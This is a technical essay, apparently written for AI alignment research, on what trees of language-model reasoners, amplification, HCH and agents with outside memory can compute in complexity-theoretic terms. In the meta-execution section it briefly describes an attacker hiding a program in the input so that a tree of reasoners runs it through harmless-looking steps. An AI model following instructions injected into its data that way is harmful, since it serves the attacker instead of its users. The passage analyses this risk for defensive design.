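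With a store, the simplest plan is to fill it from the input onward, one row at a time, and discard each row when the next is complete. But a row of the table, including the control state and head position, is the whole state that was too long to pass. A run with a gigabyte of state therefore needs about a gigabyte of storage, and a run that uses exponential memory needs exponential storage. However, no reasoner reads more than three entries of the row at a time, so the plan works well for a gigabyte of state, which fits easily on a disk but not in a context.

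If the store is too small for everything, the reasoners can keep some results and recompute the rest. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the price for one demanding pattern of reuse. A chain of n results comes first, each made from the one before. A further chain of n results then needs every result of the first chain again, in a scrambled order. If the context has room for C results and the outside memory for S, the smallest possible number of model calls is, up to a constant factor,

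n²/(C + S) + n.

Suppose n is 2²⁰, about a million. About two million calls are enough if there is room to store every result. If there is room for only 1,024 results, the computation takes at least 33 million calls, and the best schedule may take up to about four billion. Doubling the storage roughly halves the number of calls as long as the storage remains small. Moving storage between the context and an external store changes the number of calls by at most a constant factor, but it does affect how much text moves between the two.

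The number of calls here grows only as the square of n, because a small store can hold evenly spaced checkpoints and the reasoners recompute forward from the nearest one. Each entry in the table of cells has three parents, so recomputing without a store takes far more calls. I would not apply the exact formula to other patterns, but a partial store probably removes most of the calls in many of them too.

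Storing answers also works only if the same question comes back in the same form. Hubinger's p:i:j always does, but people who write their own sub-questions rarely phrase them the same way twice. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), its Affable program avoided this problem by reusing patterns of sub-questions, which Derek Elkins checked by reading them as code. Unlike stored answers, reused patterns don't remove any calls.

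In amplification, the trained model replaces the store. The human who gets p:i asks the model three questions about step i−1, and the model answers each one without calling a tree. If training worked through the 20-step table in order from the start, 441 human answers could cover it, because the model would already answer correctly about each row when the human needed that row for the next.

The model then has to produce the entries from its weights instead of reading them from the store. It could memorise the entries for a short run, but for 10³⁰ steps it needs either a rule that gives any entry quickly or enough computing time to work the entry out. For some problems in EXP no such rule exists because, by the time hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time procedure solves every instance. This doesn't affect Hubinger's proof, because he lets the optimal model use as much computation as it needs.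 A model of practical size that tried to answer such questions directly would get some of them wrong.

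## Keeping the state outside the calls

A store that holds finished answers can also hold the state. Each call then reads a small part of the state, changes it, and leaves the rest in place. A computation with a gigabyte of state and a million steps needs about a million short calls. The calls never copy the whole gigabyte from one context to the next or work out the same entry twice.

### The proof that strong HCH accesses R

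The strong HCH proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* keeps the human's state-passing strategy and changes only the description of the tape in the question. The question now contains a pointer for the tape on each side of the head. Each pointer leads to a stored text that holds one symbol and a pointer to the next text, so each side is a linked list that begins next to the head and runs outwards.

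Here is the adding machine after six steps, in control state carry with its head on the third digit of 1010. Names that begin with @ are pointers.

`add one to 1011 : carry : @A : 1 : @B`

| Stored text | Symbol | Next cell outwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | @C |
| B | 0 | none |
| C | 1 | none |

The reasoner looks up "carry" and 1 in the machine's table, which gives a 0 to write and a move to the left. The cell on the left is in text A, so the reasoner opens A and finds 0 and @C. The cell that the head is leaving now belongs to the tape on the right, so the reasoner stores a new text D, which holds 0 and the pointer @B. The next question is:

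`add one to 1011 : carry : @C : 0 : @D`

The reasoner opened one text and wrote one, and would have done the same on a tape of a trillion cells. If a pointer has no target, the head has reached unused tape and the symbol is blank. Hubinger links the lists in both directions, but each call only touches the end nearest the head, so links pointing away from the head are enough.

Copying the original problem is now the only work that grows, and it takes time proportional to n. The proof no longer depends on how much memory the machine uses. The induction on the number of steps left works as before, so amplification with strong HCH accesses R, the class of problems that some always-halting machine decides. In the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, the only other scheme that accesses R is market making with pointers.

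Cell-by-cell recomputation can't solve every problem in R because some, including the sample problem about whole numbers, take doubly exponential time, which makes the step numbers too long to read. With pointers, no question includes a step or cell number. The reasoner finds the right cell because the store links it to the previous cell.

The proof assumes that pointers can lead to text of any length. The human reads very little of it, but all of it has to be stored, and each step can add another text. The proof also assumes that the optimal model answers correctly even when a question's pointers lead to enormous texts. Giving that model unlimited computation is a much stronger assumption for R than for EXP, because no limit on running time fixed in advance covers every problem in R.

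The other assumption is that the machine is known to halt. As with state passing, a machine that runs forever never gives an answer. With polynomial memory, the machine has a limited number of configurations, so a human can add a step counter that stops it once it must be repeating itself. With unlimited memory, no general method can find such a limit, because it would solve the halting problem, which lies outside R. Someone therefore has to prove that the machine halts before relying on the answer. A practical system would more likely cap the number of calls and return "unfinished" at the cap, but it could then no longer decide every problem in R.

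Ought makes the same point about computational power with a simpler setup. Workers with pointers don't need a tree, because a line of workers who each do one step on a linked tape is already computationally universal, meaning it can run any program.

### Meta-execution

Meta-execution is Christiano's proposal for using a tree of reasoners to make even a single reasoner's decision. If a reasoner is about to receive a paragraph from an untrusted source, meta-execution puts the paragraph behind a pointer, and a new tree works out what that reasoner should do with it. In Ought's illustration, the hidden text is a chain of words, each of which is a chain of letters, so a member of the tree might see one letter and a pointer to the rest. This is partly for security, since a text that could manipulate a person who read all of it may have no effect on people who each see one letter.

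Meta-execution is Turing complete, so it can run any Turing machine. One pointer can refer to the tape and another to the position of the head, or the reasoners can use the two linked lists from Hubinger's proof. This weakens the security case, because a tree that can run any program can run one that an attacker has written into the input, while each reasoner carries out a harmless-looking step. This happens only if the reasoners in effect follow instructions they find in the data. But a tree that answers general questions has to carry out procedures that its users describe, so its reasoners need some way to tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, which is harder when each reasoner sees only a fragment.

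### An agent that walks on a graph

Hubinger's human writes new texts and never changes old ones. An agent that can rewrite what it has stored needs even less. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) introduces the Quest Graph, a network of nodes that each hold a fixed goal and a response the agent can overwrite. At any moment the agent sees only its current node, called the focus, and a fixed number of that node's neighbours. It can add a node, write a response and move to a neighbour, or stop. It remembers nothing between actions.

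Seeing two neighbours is enough to run any Turing machine. The nodes form a line, one for each tape cell. Each response records the cell's symbol, the control state after the head's last visit, and the direction in which the head left. After six steps the adding machine looks like this, with the focus on cell 3:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blank |
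| Control state | seek | seek | seek | carry | carry |
| Head left towards the | right | right | right | left | left |

The agent sees cells 2, 3 and 4. It needs the current control state, which is stored in the cell the head just left. Cell 3 is marked "right", so the head last left it towards the right, and on a line it must have come back from that side. The agent reads "carry" from cell 4, writes 0, "carry" and "left" into cell 3, and moves to cell 2. (Viriyasuthee's explanation of this rule swaps the two sides, but the paper's table of actions is correct.) When the agent reaches the end of the line, it adds a blank cell before going on. Each machine step therefore takes one action, plus one more whenever the tape grows.

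Viriyasuthee argues that free rewriting makes good behaviour hard to learn and destroys the record of how the agent reached its answer. The paper therefore also studies agents that only open sub-tasks and report back. These agents are no longer Turing complete if each task can have only a fixed number of sub-tasks. They become Turing complete again with retrieval, in which the system gives every node a tag and the agent can ask for the latest response stored under a matching tag.

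The system simulates a Turing machine by tagging each tape cell with a number. When the head moves right, the agent opens a sub-task whose tag is one higher than the current one and retrieves the last symbol stored under that tag. When the head moves left, the agent finishes the sub-task and returns to the parent, which holds the symbol for the cell on the left. If the head then moves right again, the agent continues from a fresh copy of the parent, so the number of sub-tasks under each node stays bounded.

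This only works if the supply of tags is unlimited. A finite set of tags allows only finitely many combinations of stored responses, and the agent could carry the whole combination in one response, so retrieval would add nothing. Viriyasuthee concludes that ordinary document retrieval, in which a model writes each query from a bounded context, has this weakness. In the stronger version, the system computes each new tag from the current node's tag, so the position on the tape is stored outside the agent, which never has to write it out.

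The difference matters less in practice, because a model that writes its own queries will run out of disk space long before it runs out of addresses. A ten-digit query can pick out any of ten billion records. The more important benefit of retrieval is that, like memoisation, it avoids recomputing earlier results. In a chain of 30 results that each depend on all the earlier ones, an agent with tags looks up 435 dependencies, while an agent that recomputes everything needs at least 537 million operations.

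### A language model that reads a queue

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows how to do the same thing with an off-the-shelf language model. The memory is a string of symbols that can be far longer than the model's context window. In each round, the model reads the first two symbols, and the system appends the model's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The string therefore moves past the model one symbol at a time, as in the queue arrangement described earlier.

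Each symbol in the string combines a tape symbol, the control state if the head is there, and a marker that helps move the head. When a symbol drops off the front, it returns at the end in a form that can depend on the symbol to its right but not on the one to its left, so information can only travel leftwards. To move the head left, the model waits until the head's cell is second in the string and then passes the control state to the cell in front of it. With n symbols in the string, the whole move takes 2n rounds.

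A move to the right is much more expensive because the message has to go all the way round the loop. The construction uses a fast marker, which shifts one cell left each time the string goes round, and a slow marker, which shifts one cell left only when the fast one passes it. When the slow marker finally reaches the cell to the right of the start, it stays there long enough for a third marker to travel round with the news that this cell is the new position of the head. The total is

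n(n − 1)² + 3n

rounds. For a string of 1,000 symbols, a left move takes 2,000 rounds and a right move takes 998 million. At one second a round, a single right move would last about 32 years.

Schuurmans and colleagues applied this construction to a known universal Turing machine with 15 control states and two tape symbols. The result has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules of the form "if the first two symbols are these, output this". They put all the rules into one prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, turned off random sampling, and tested each rule separately. The model applied every rule correctly.

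This is better evidence than a long successful run. Every round of every possible computation is one of the 2,027 cases, so if the model is deterministic and nobody changes it, no later step can involve a new case. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols instead of one, which lengthens the tape when the head reaches its end. Without them, the string never grows, and the system can only run machines that stay within the space of their input.

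The paper describes the model as computing "without external intervention", which is true in the sense that no other program makes any decisions. But a program still has to store the string, feed the model the next two symbols and append the output. The model only looks up rules, and the paper proves that a table of four-symbol sequences, a far simpler kind of language model, could also run any Turing machine this way.

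### What the store takes over from the messages

All these constructions avoid both the context limit and the work of recomputation, but the messages alone no longer record the simulation. With state passing, anyone who has two consecutive questions can check the step between them. The question `add one to 1011 : carry : @C : 0 : @D` can't be checked without the store, because its meaning depends on what C and D contain. If the store is rewritable, the earlier contents may have been overwritten.

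Ought recommends stored texts that nobody can change, for a related reason. A worker's job is then easy to describe, because it only has to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who asked. Good behaviour is much harder to define if a worker can alter data that someone far away in the tree will read. Unchangeable texts also limit the damage from a bad call, since it can only mislead workers who receive its answer, directly or through others. They also keep a full history, because an old question still leads to the tape as it stood at that step. But they can take much more storage. A billion steps on a tape of a thousand cells can leave a billion stored texts, while a rewritable tape still has a thousand cells. Deleting the texts that no current question leads to recovers the space but loses the history.

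An error also lasts longer in a store. A call that recomputes a cell from the start has a new chance to get it right, but every call that reads a wrong stored symbol gets the same wrong symbol. The error may stay on the tape for thousands of steps before the head returns to it, and the reasoner who then reads it sees a symbol that looks valid. A reasoner who holds the whole state has at least some chance of noticing that the symbol doesn't make sense.

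The database is probably the part a builder needs to worry about least, since ordinary software copies and fetches text far more reliably than a person or a language model does. Tampering is also fairly easy to catch if each pointer includes a fingerprint computed from the text it leads to, because changed text no longer matches its fingerprint. But this check doesn't catch mistakes a reasoner made when writing the text, because the fingerprint is computed from the text with those mistakes already in it.

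## How depth and context length fix what a tree can compute

Most of the results so far give lower bounds on what a tree can compute. The length of the longest context, L, and the depth of the tree, D, largely determine what it can't compute, however its reasoners split up the work. The limits below apply to trees that send plain text and store nothing outside the calls.

### The limit set by context length

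Suppose no context in a tree is longer than L symbols, and a reasoner always answers the same question the same way. Then there are only finitely many possible questions, at most 2 to the power of a constant times L, written 2^O(L). With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, for example, there are 2,047, counting the empty one. Given enough time, a single program can compute the answers to all of them.

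The program starts with a table that lists every question with a blank beside it. It goes down the table and runs one reasoner on each unanswered question. When the reasoner asks a sub-question, the program looks up the answer in the table. If the answer is still blank, the program abandons that run and moves to the next unanswered question. If the reasoner finishes, the program writes its answer into the table. The program repeats this pass through the table until a pass adds no new answers.

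Every pass but the last fills at least one blank, so there are at most 2^O(L) passes. Each pass runs at most 2^O(L) reasoners. Each run takes at most 2^O(L) steps, because a reasoner with L symbols of working space has only that many possible configurations, and a longer run would repeat one and loop. Multiplying these bounds gives at most 2^O(L) steps in total.

Yang and colleagues prove this limit as their Theorem 4, for contexts at least as long as the input. The extra calls in a tree without memoisation only repeat questions, so they don't let it solve more problems. Cell-by-cell recomputation has been proven to reach EXP, so given this limit, trees with polynomially long contexts solve exactly the problems in EXP. Hubinger's EXP result for weak HCH therefore can't be improved, as long as every chain of sub-questions ends.

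If some chains never end, the questions that depend on them stay blank after the last pass, so the program can detect that the tree will never answer them.

The cap on message length has to hold for the whole tree, as in Hubinger's proofs, where every message stays within a polynomial of the original question's length. If each reasoner only had to stay within a polynomial of the length of the question it received, each question could be one symbol longer than the last. The tape could then grow without bound, and plain state passing could run any Turing machine.

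Pointers remove the limit because a short question containing a pointer can refer to any of infinitely many texts, so no finite table of answers covers every case. A rewritable store also removes it, because the right answer to a question can change when the store changes.

### The limit set by depth

A program can also evaluate a tree by following one line of calls down to the bottom, returning the answer, and discarding each context as soon as its call finishes. At any moment it holds only the contexts of the calls that are still open. There are at most D of these, so it needs about

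D · L

symbols of memory, however many calls the tree makes. With contexts of 1,000 symbols and a depth of 1,000, that is a million symbols, even if every reasoner makes two calls and the tree has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

When D and L are both polynomial, the tree can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't solve anything outside PSPACE because the product of D and L is also polynomial. It can solve everything inside PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory that halts takes at most exponentially many steps, and a tree of managers that each pass the state to two children needs depth only logarithmic in the number of steps, so polynomial depth is enough.

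The cell-by-cell trees that reach EXP are exponentially deep. By the count above, no way of splitting up the work would let polynomially deep trees solve every problem in EXP unless PSPACE = EXP. More than exponential depth never helps, because a chain of calls longer than the number of distinct questions must repeat a question and therefore never ends.

### The alternation theorem

Long before language models, *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) proved both limits for an abstract device called an alternating Turing machine. A nondeterministic Turing machine accepts if at least one of its possible choices leads to acceptance. An alternating machine can also require, at some steps, that all the choices lead to acceptance, so it combines the results of some branches with "or" and others with "and".

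Chandra and colleagues describe an alternating Turing machine as a family of parallel processes. A process that reaches a branch starts independent child processes, which each return yes or no to their parent and then terminate. The processes form a tree of reasoners with one-word answers. The machine's running time corresponds to the depth of the tree, and its memory to the length of a context.

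| Alternating machine with | Tree of reasoners with | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| logarithmic memory | contexts much shorter than the input, which reasoners read a symbol at a time | P |
| polynomial time | polynomial depth and polynomial contexts | PSPACE |
| polynomial memory | polynomial contexts and any depth | EXP |
| exponential time | exponential depth and exponential contexts | problems solvable in exponential memory |

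Their proof that alternating polynomial memory stays within EXP is the table-filling argument, with the machine's configurations in place of questions. Their proof that alternating polynomial time stays within PSPACE evaluates the tree one branch at a time and uses even less memory than D · L. The program keeps the current configuration and the branch it took at each level, and recomputes a waiting configuration from the top when it needs one. This works with yes-or-no answers because the program tries the next branch of an "or" only when the earlier ones have failed, so the branch number also records their answers.

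The other direction of the proof is that an alternating machine can do any polynomial-memory computation in polynomial time. To check that a machine gets from one configuration to another in k steps, the alternating machine guesses the configuration halfway through and then checks both halves. For example, to check that the adding machine turns 1011 into 1100 in eight steps, it guesses the configuration after four steps, when the tape still reads 1011 and the head is on the blank beyond it. Two more rounds of guessing reduce the claim to single steps, which it can check against the adding machine's rules.

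A machine with S cells of memory can run for exponentially many steps, so the halving takes about S levels. Writing down a guess at each level takes about S steps, so the total time is about S². Because of this squaring, alternating time and ordinary memory match only approximately. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) lists the two as equal for every time limit, which is more than the 1981 proofs establish. The squaring makes no difference to PSPACE, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial.

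The tree of managers can't run its two halves at the same time because it has to compute the halfway state instead of guessing it.

To show that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve every problem in EXP, Chandra and colleagues work backwards through the table of tape cells, as in the game described earlier. The lecture notes *Alternating Turing machines* (2022) describe the same proof using a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A machine's run becomes a huge circuit, and an alternating machine evaluates it from output to input, remembering only the gate it has reached.

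### Single contexts, shallow trees and richer controllers

Yang and colleagues' Theorems 2 to 5 show how much a language model gains from each level of nesting. Theorem 2 covers a model that makes no calls and erases nothing. Its context of S tokens has room for a computation of about S steps. The model can't do much more than S² steps' worth of work, because it writes at most S tokens and looks back over at most S tokens for each one. When S is polynomial in the input length, such models can solve exactly the problems in P.

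Theorem 3 adds one level of calls. The outer context only launches calls, while the inner one does the computation. The inner context begins with a summary of the machine's configuration, at most N tokens long, and the model adds one token per machine step. After 2N steps, the model writes a new summary and returns it to the outer context as an unfinished call. The outer context completes the call, which starts a fresh inner context from the summary.

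Launching a call also deletes the call's text from the outer context, so the outer context stays almost empty however long the run lasts. Any computation whose memory fits in the context can therefore run at a depth of two. The summaries add about 50% to the tokens used for the working.

Without that deletion, a reasoner keeps every answer it receives, as a person taking notes or an ordinary chat model does, and each call uses up at least one token of its context. A reasoner can then make at most L calls, and a tree of depth D has fewer than L^D calls in all. If depth is constant and context length is polynomial, the number of calls is polynomial, so the tree can't solve problems outside P. At a depth of four, reasoners with 1,000-token contexts could in theory make about a billion calls at the bottom level. If each answer takes 100 tokens, they can make only 1,000.

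Theorem 5 gives the matching upper limit. At constant depth, only a constant number of contexts are open at once, so an ordinary machine with memory proportional to L can run the whole tree. Such a machine can also run any system that works in a single context without recursive calls, however it manages that context, because everything the system remembers fits in L symbols. Summarising reaches this limit, so an agent that hands subtasks to helpers who can't call helpers of their own has no more power, in this sense, than one that writes good summaries.

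| Arrangement, with polynomial contexts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One context, nothing erased | P |
| Constant depth, every answer kept | P |
| One context with summaries | PSPACE |
| Constant depth, old calls deleted | PSPACE |
| Polynomial depth | PSPACE |
| Unlimited depth | EXP |

Practical systems surround the model with a controller, a program that reads the model's output, adds instructions, calls tools and decides when to start a subtask. Yang and colleagues' examples include a loop that summarises whenever the context fills up, and a pair of programs in which a verifier sends the unproved steps of a proof back to a prover as new goals. Theorem 4 covers every such controller, because the table-filling argument allows each call to run any program that uses at most L symbols of working memory. Simple calls and returns already reach the limit, so a more elaborate controller can't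 solve a larger class of problems.

The theorem assumes that each tool always returns the same output for the same input, and that this output can be computed in time 2^O(L) with memory proportional to L. A tool that solves harder problems raises the limit. A database that the agent can rewrite doesn't meet these assumptions, which is why agents with an outside store can exceed the limit. The theorem also ignores constant factors, so a good controller may still save a lot of time and money.

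### Depth as rounds of amplification

Depth also determines how long amplification takes to train. In an idealised version, training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the model learns to imitate the human helped by the previous round's model:

M_r(q) = H(q, M_(r−1)).

After one round, the model correctly answers questions that the human can answer without help. After two rounds, it also correctly answers questions whose sub-questions the human can answer without help. By induction, r rounds are enough for every question whose tree is at most r calls deep.

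Passing state along a nested chain, with one machine step per call, takes T rounds for a run of T steps. A tree in which each manager has k children takes about log_k T rounds. For a million steps at 100 steps per call, the chain takes 10,000 rounds and a tree with ten children per manager takes five. Recomputing the table cell by cell takes about T rounds, because the model can't reliably compute a row until it has learned the previous one.

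The problem is hard for the model even with few rounds. In the five-round example, the model has to advance the state by 100 steps in one answer after the first round, 1,000 after the second, and a million after the fifth. For a computation with no known shortcut, such as repeated squaring, a model of practical size would probably fail at some round. The system would then still need to run part of the tree to answer questions. In real training the rounds may overlap, but correct answers still have to spread from easy questions to hard ones unless the model guesses the pattern early.

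Amplification appears in the literature under both PSPACE and EXP because different results assume different numbers of rounds. After polynomially many rounds, the model gives the answers of a tree of polynomial depth, so the result stays within PSPACE if the starting model adds no power of its own. Hubinger's definition of access sets no limit on rounds. It assumes a model that already matches the human on every question, which amounts to a tree of any depth, so it gives EXP.

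*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* instead obtains its PSPACE result by passing state along a chain. The chain can be exponentially deep, so the strategy may need exponentially many rounds, although a tree of managers would reach the same class in polynomially many rounds.

### Training on approval instead of imitation

The same post shows that two related training schemes are at least as powerful as amplification by imitation. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes an answer and the human scores it with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, one model learns to predict the scores of a human helped by models trained earlier, and another learns to produce answers that the first scores highly.

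In Hubinger's proof, the human always works out H(q, M), the answer they would give to question q with the model's help, and scores the model's answer by how close it is to theirs. An exact match scores highest, so an optimal model satisfies M(q) = H(q, M), as in imitation.

For recursive reward modelling, he treats each question as a task whose only action is to answer it. An optimal reward model reproduces the human's scoring rule, and the agent that maximises the reward again matches the human. The paper that proposed recursive reward modelling had proved only that it reaches NP.

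Both schemes can therefore use the human's strategies from amplification, and the PSPACE and EXP lower bounds carry over. The only extra requirement is that the human can compare two answers in polynomial time, which is easy here because the answers are short.

The 2^O(L) limit also carries over. Each question has only 2^O(L) possible answers, so a table-filling program can try them all and keep the one the human scores highest.

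These proofs don't show that approval has any advantage over imitation. In Hubinger's proof, the human always produces the right answer before scoring the model's, so the proof doesn't cover the case people usually hope for, where a human recognises a good answer they couldn't have produced.

### When the context never grows

So far, L could grow with the problem. When L is fixed in advance, the model has to read any input longer than L in pieces, and the limits on what a tree can compute are much stricter.

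A model with no other memory then has only finitely many states, and Viriyasuthee proves that it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once from left to right. Such a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether a string of brackets of any length is balanced, because the number of unclosed brackets can exceed its number of states.

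Adding a hierarchy helps somewhat. If Viriyasuthee's agents can only open subtasks and report back, and each task has a fixed number of subtasks, they are equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The waiting tasks form the stack.

An agent that can open subtasks can check that brackets match by opening a subtask at each opening bracket and finishing it at the matching closing one. But it can't check that a list contains equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order. It can open a subtask for each A and close one for each B, but then no open subtasks are left to count the Cs.

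If the agent can create several subtasks and choose among them later, it becomes a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, which can handle some further patterns but still not the pattern of As, Bs and Cs. Viriyasuthee classifies ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, as deterministic, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and picks between them, as nondeterministic. The classification assumes that these systems have no outside memory for earlier results.

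Opening subtasks helps here because the parent resumes reading the input where its subtask stopped. Chandra and colleagues studied alternating finite automata, which instead split into copies that each read the rest of the input separately and report yes or no. These automata can recognise only what ordinary finite automata can, but replacing one that has k states can take an ordinary automaton with as many as 2^(2^k) states. For five states, that is about 4.3 billion.

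Branching and a stack are much more powerful together than either is alone. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating pushdown automata can solve any problem that an ordinary machine solves in time cⁿ for some constant c, even though each copy has only a stack and a fixed number of control states.

Demirci and Say describe an alternating machine as a judge who listens to a prover and a refuter argue. A judge with a fixed amount of memory can settle only the problems that a finite automaton can. If the judge may also toss a constant number of coins, it can settle every problem in P. The debaters describe the run of a machine with several reading heads, and the judge secretly picks one head at random and checks every claim about it. A prover who lies about any head risks being caught, and repeating the debate makes it unlikely that a lie goes undetected.

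These results concern inputs of unlimited length. For a problem of fixed size, the number of states is no obstacle, because a context of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. A builder is much more likely to find that the state doesn't fit in the context, as in the gigabyte example earlier.

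## What the simulation costs in calls and in serial time

The limits in the previous section don't restrict how many calls a tree can make. In practice, running a tree requires enough compute for all its calls, enough time for its serial steps, and reasoners with long enough contexts. Reducing one of these requirements usually increases another.

Passing the whole state takes few calls but saves no serial time, even in a tree of managers. Recomputing the state cell by cell shrinks the context, but the steps must still run in order.

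### Guessing the midpoint

To save serial time, a tree has to start the second half of the run before the first half has finished, from a state not yet computed. It can do this by guessing the midpoint state, as in the alternation theorem. Walter Savitch had published the idea in 1970 as a way to save memory. With enough reasoners, the tree can check both halves of the run for every guess in parallel.

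For a run of 2²⁰ steps (1,048,576) on a machine whose state fits in 40 bits, the top reasoner gets a starting state A and a final state B and has to say whether the machine goes from A to B in that many steps. It doesn't know the midpoint state, so it tries all 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. For each candidate M, it asks one fresh reasoner whether the machine goes from A to M in 2¹⁹ steps, and another whether it goes from M to B in 2¹⁹ steps. If both say yes for any candidate, the answer is yes. Twenty halvings reduce the question to single steps, which a reasoner can check against the machine's rules.

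No reasoner can read two trillion replies, but each can split the candidates into ten ranges and give each range to a helper, who splits it again. One halving then takes 13 layers of calls, and all 20 halvings take about 260. At ten minutes a call, the tree finishes in under two days, compared with twenty years for the chain. But it needs an absurd number of calls. Every question leads to 2⁴¹ questions at the next halving, so the bottom of the tree has 2⁸²⁰ calls, or about 10²⁴⁷.

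Almost all of these guesses are wasted, because a deterministic machine that starts in A can be in only one state 2¹⁹ steps later. With a store, the reasoners don't need to guess. They write a table that lists the next state for each of the 2⁴⁰ possible states. They then look up each entry in that same table to build a second one, which lists the state two steps later. The third table covers four steps, the fourth covers eight, and the twenty-first covers the whole run. The tables take about 23 trillion calls but only 21 rounds, or three and a half hours. Each table fills about 5.5 terabytes, and the reasoners can delete it when the next one is complete.

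| Arrangement, for 2²⁰ steps and a 40-bit state | Total calls | Rounds that must follow one another | Largest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one step per call | 1 million | 1 million | two states |
| Managers with two children each | 2 million | 2 million | three states |
| Cell by cell, nothing stored | roughly 10^500,000 | 1 million | a few cells and a step number |
| Cell by cell, answers stored | 42 million | 1 million | a few cells and a step number |
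| Midpoint guessing | about 10²⁴⁷ | about 260 | three states |
| Doubling tables, stored | 23 trillion | 21 | three states |

Doubling tables shorten even the six-digit squaring job described at the start, which takes nineteen years if people do the rounds in order. There are at most a million possible remainders, so 20 tables need about 20 million calls. One more person then looks up seven entries in a row, because the number of rounds, a million, is a sum of seven powers of two. A million people could finish the job in an afternoon.

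The method stops working as the state grows, because each extra bit doubles the size of the tables. A state of 300 bits, about forty letters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### What every serial computation allows

The possible speedup is much smaller when the state may be as long as the run itself. In 1985 Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that an alternating machine can carry out any T-step computation in time proportional to T / log T. An alternating machine follows all its branches at once, so this is also an upper bound on the serial time of a tree with no limit on its calls. The saving is at most a factor of about log T, which is about 20 for a million steps and 100 for 10³⁰. The constant factor in the theorem may cancel much of the saving for a million steps.

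The proof uses a graph of which values in the computation depend on which others, cut into an earlier half and a later half. If only a few values cross the cut, the machine guesses them and checks both halves at once. If many values cross, it handles the halves one after the other. This second case takes less time because the links that cross the cut no longer count towards the work inside either half. Repeating this choice within each half saves the factor of log T.

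Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, described T / log T as the best known bound and asked whether T^(1−ε) was achievable for some fixed ε > 0. A positive answer would also prove that the formula game given earlier as a sample PSPACE problem takes more than linear time, which nobody had yet proved.

Williams's own theorem is about memory. Any multitape Turing machine that runs for T steps can be simulated in memory proportional to

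√(T log T).

The previous best bound on memory was T / log T, which Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved in the 1970s. For a million steps, the old bound is about 52,000 cells and the new one about 4,600, ignoring constant factors. A machine can reuse memory but not time, as Lance Fortnow notes in CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*.

The theorem doesn't give a parallel speed-up. Midpoint guessing turns a computation with S cells of memory into an alternating one that takes time S². With S = √(T log T), that is T log T, which is slower than running the computation directly. But if someone reduced the memory to T^(1/2−ε), the same conversion would give alternating time T^(1−2ε), a large improvement on Dymond and Tompa.

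### How Williams turns a long run into a tree

The middle of Williams's proof is worth following step by step because it is a tree of evaluators that each read a few short messages.

Williams first cuts the run into time blocks of b steps and each tape into blocks of b cells. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had shown how to rearrange any machine, using one extra tape and a constant factor more time, so that its heads cross from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block. For a million steps, he sets b to about 4,600, which gives about 230 time blocks.

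Each node of the tree stands for one tape's block at the end of one time block. Its value contains the symbols in that tape block, the control state and the head's position. To compute it, the evaluator needs the control state and head positions from the previous time block, and the current contents of the tape blocks under the heads, which may be much older. Suppose a head works in tape block 7 during time block 50, leaves, and does not return until time block 80. The evaluator for time block 80 takes the contents of tape block 7 from time block 50 and the control state from time block 79. With p tapes, it reads at most 2p messages of about b symbols each, then simulates b steps without reading the rest of the tape.

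The evaluator needs a way to tell which earlier nodes to call. At the end of each time block, each head moves one tape block left or right or stays where it is, so a list of these moves determines where every head has been. The list isn't known in advance, so Williams tries every possible one. For a three-tape machine with 230 time blocks there are about 10³²⁹ lists, but each takes about 1,100 bits to write down, and the simulation stores only one at a time. Each evaluator checks that the heads' moves match the list. If they don't, it returns FAIL, which every evaluator above it passes up to the root.

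Several nodes may depend on the same earlier node, so the dependencies form a graph. Williams unrolls this graph into a tree by giving each node its own copy of every node it depends on. The tree is about T/b levels high, with up to 2p children per node, so in the example it could have around 10¹⁷⁹ nodes.

Evaluating this tree the usual way, one branch at a time, saves no memory. The tree has depth about T/b and contexts of length b, so by the D · L bound from the previous section, the evaluation still takes about T cells.

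### Reusing memory that is already full

The last step uses an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz for the Tree Evaluation problem, in which each leaf holds a short string and every other node computes a given function of its children's strings. Their method lets all levels of the tree share one set of registers. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) explains that the same memory holds the values for a whole path down from the root.

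The registers already contain values that higher levels need, so Cook and Mertz have each child add its answer to whatever a register contains and subtract it later, which restores the old contents. The parent must therefore compute its function from answers mixed with unrelated numbers.

In a small example with arithmetic modulo 7, two registers hold 1 and 3, which belong to another level. The children's answers are 2 and 3, and the parent must compute their product, 6. It runs three rounds, multiplying the registers' original contents by 1 in the first, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. In each round, the children then add their answers to the registers.

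| Multiplier | First register | Second register | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 18, leaves 4 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 3 = 9, leaves 2 | 8, leaves 1 |
| 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 12 + 3 = 15, leaves 1 | 6 |

The products add up to 11, which is 4 modulo 7. This is three times the answer modulo 7, so the parent recovers 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 is also 4 modulo 7. The old contents cancel, whatever their values, because 1 + 2 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 16 are both multiples of 7.

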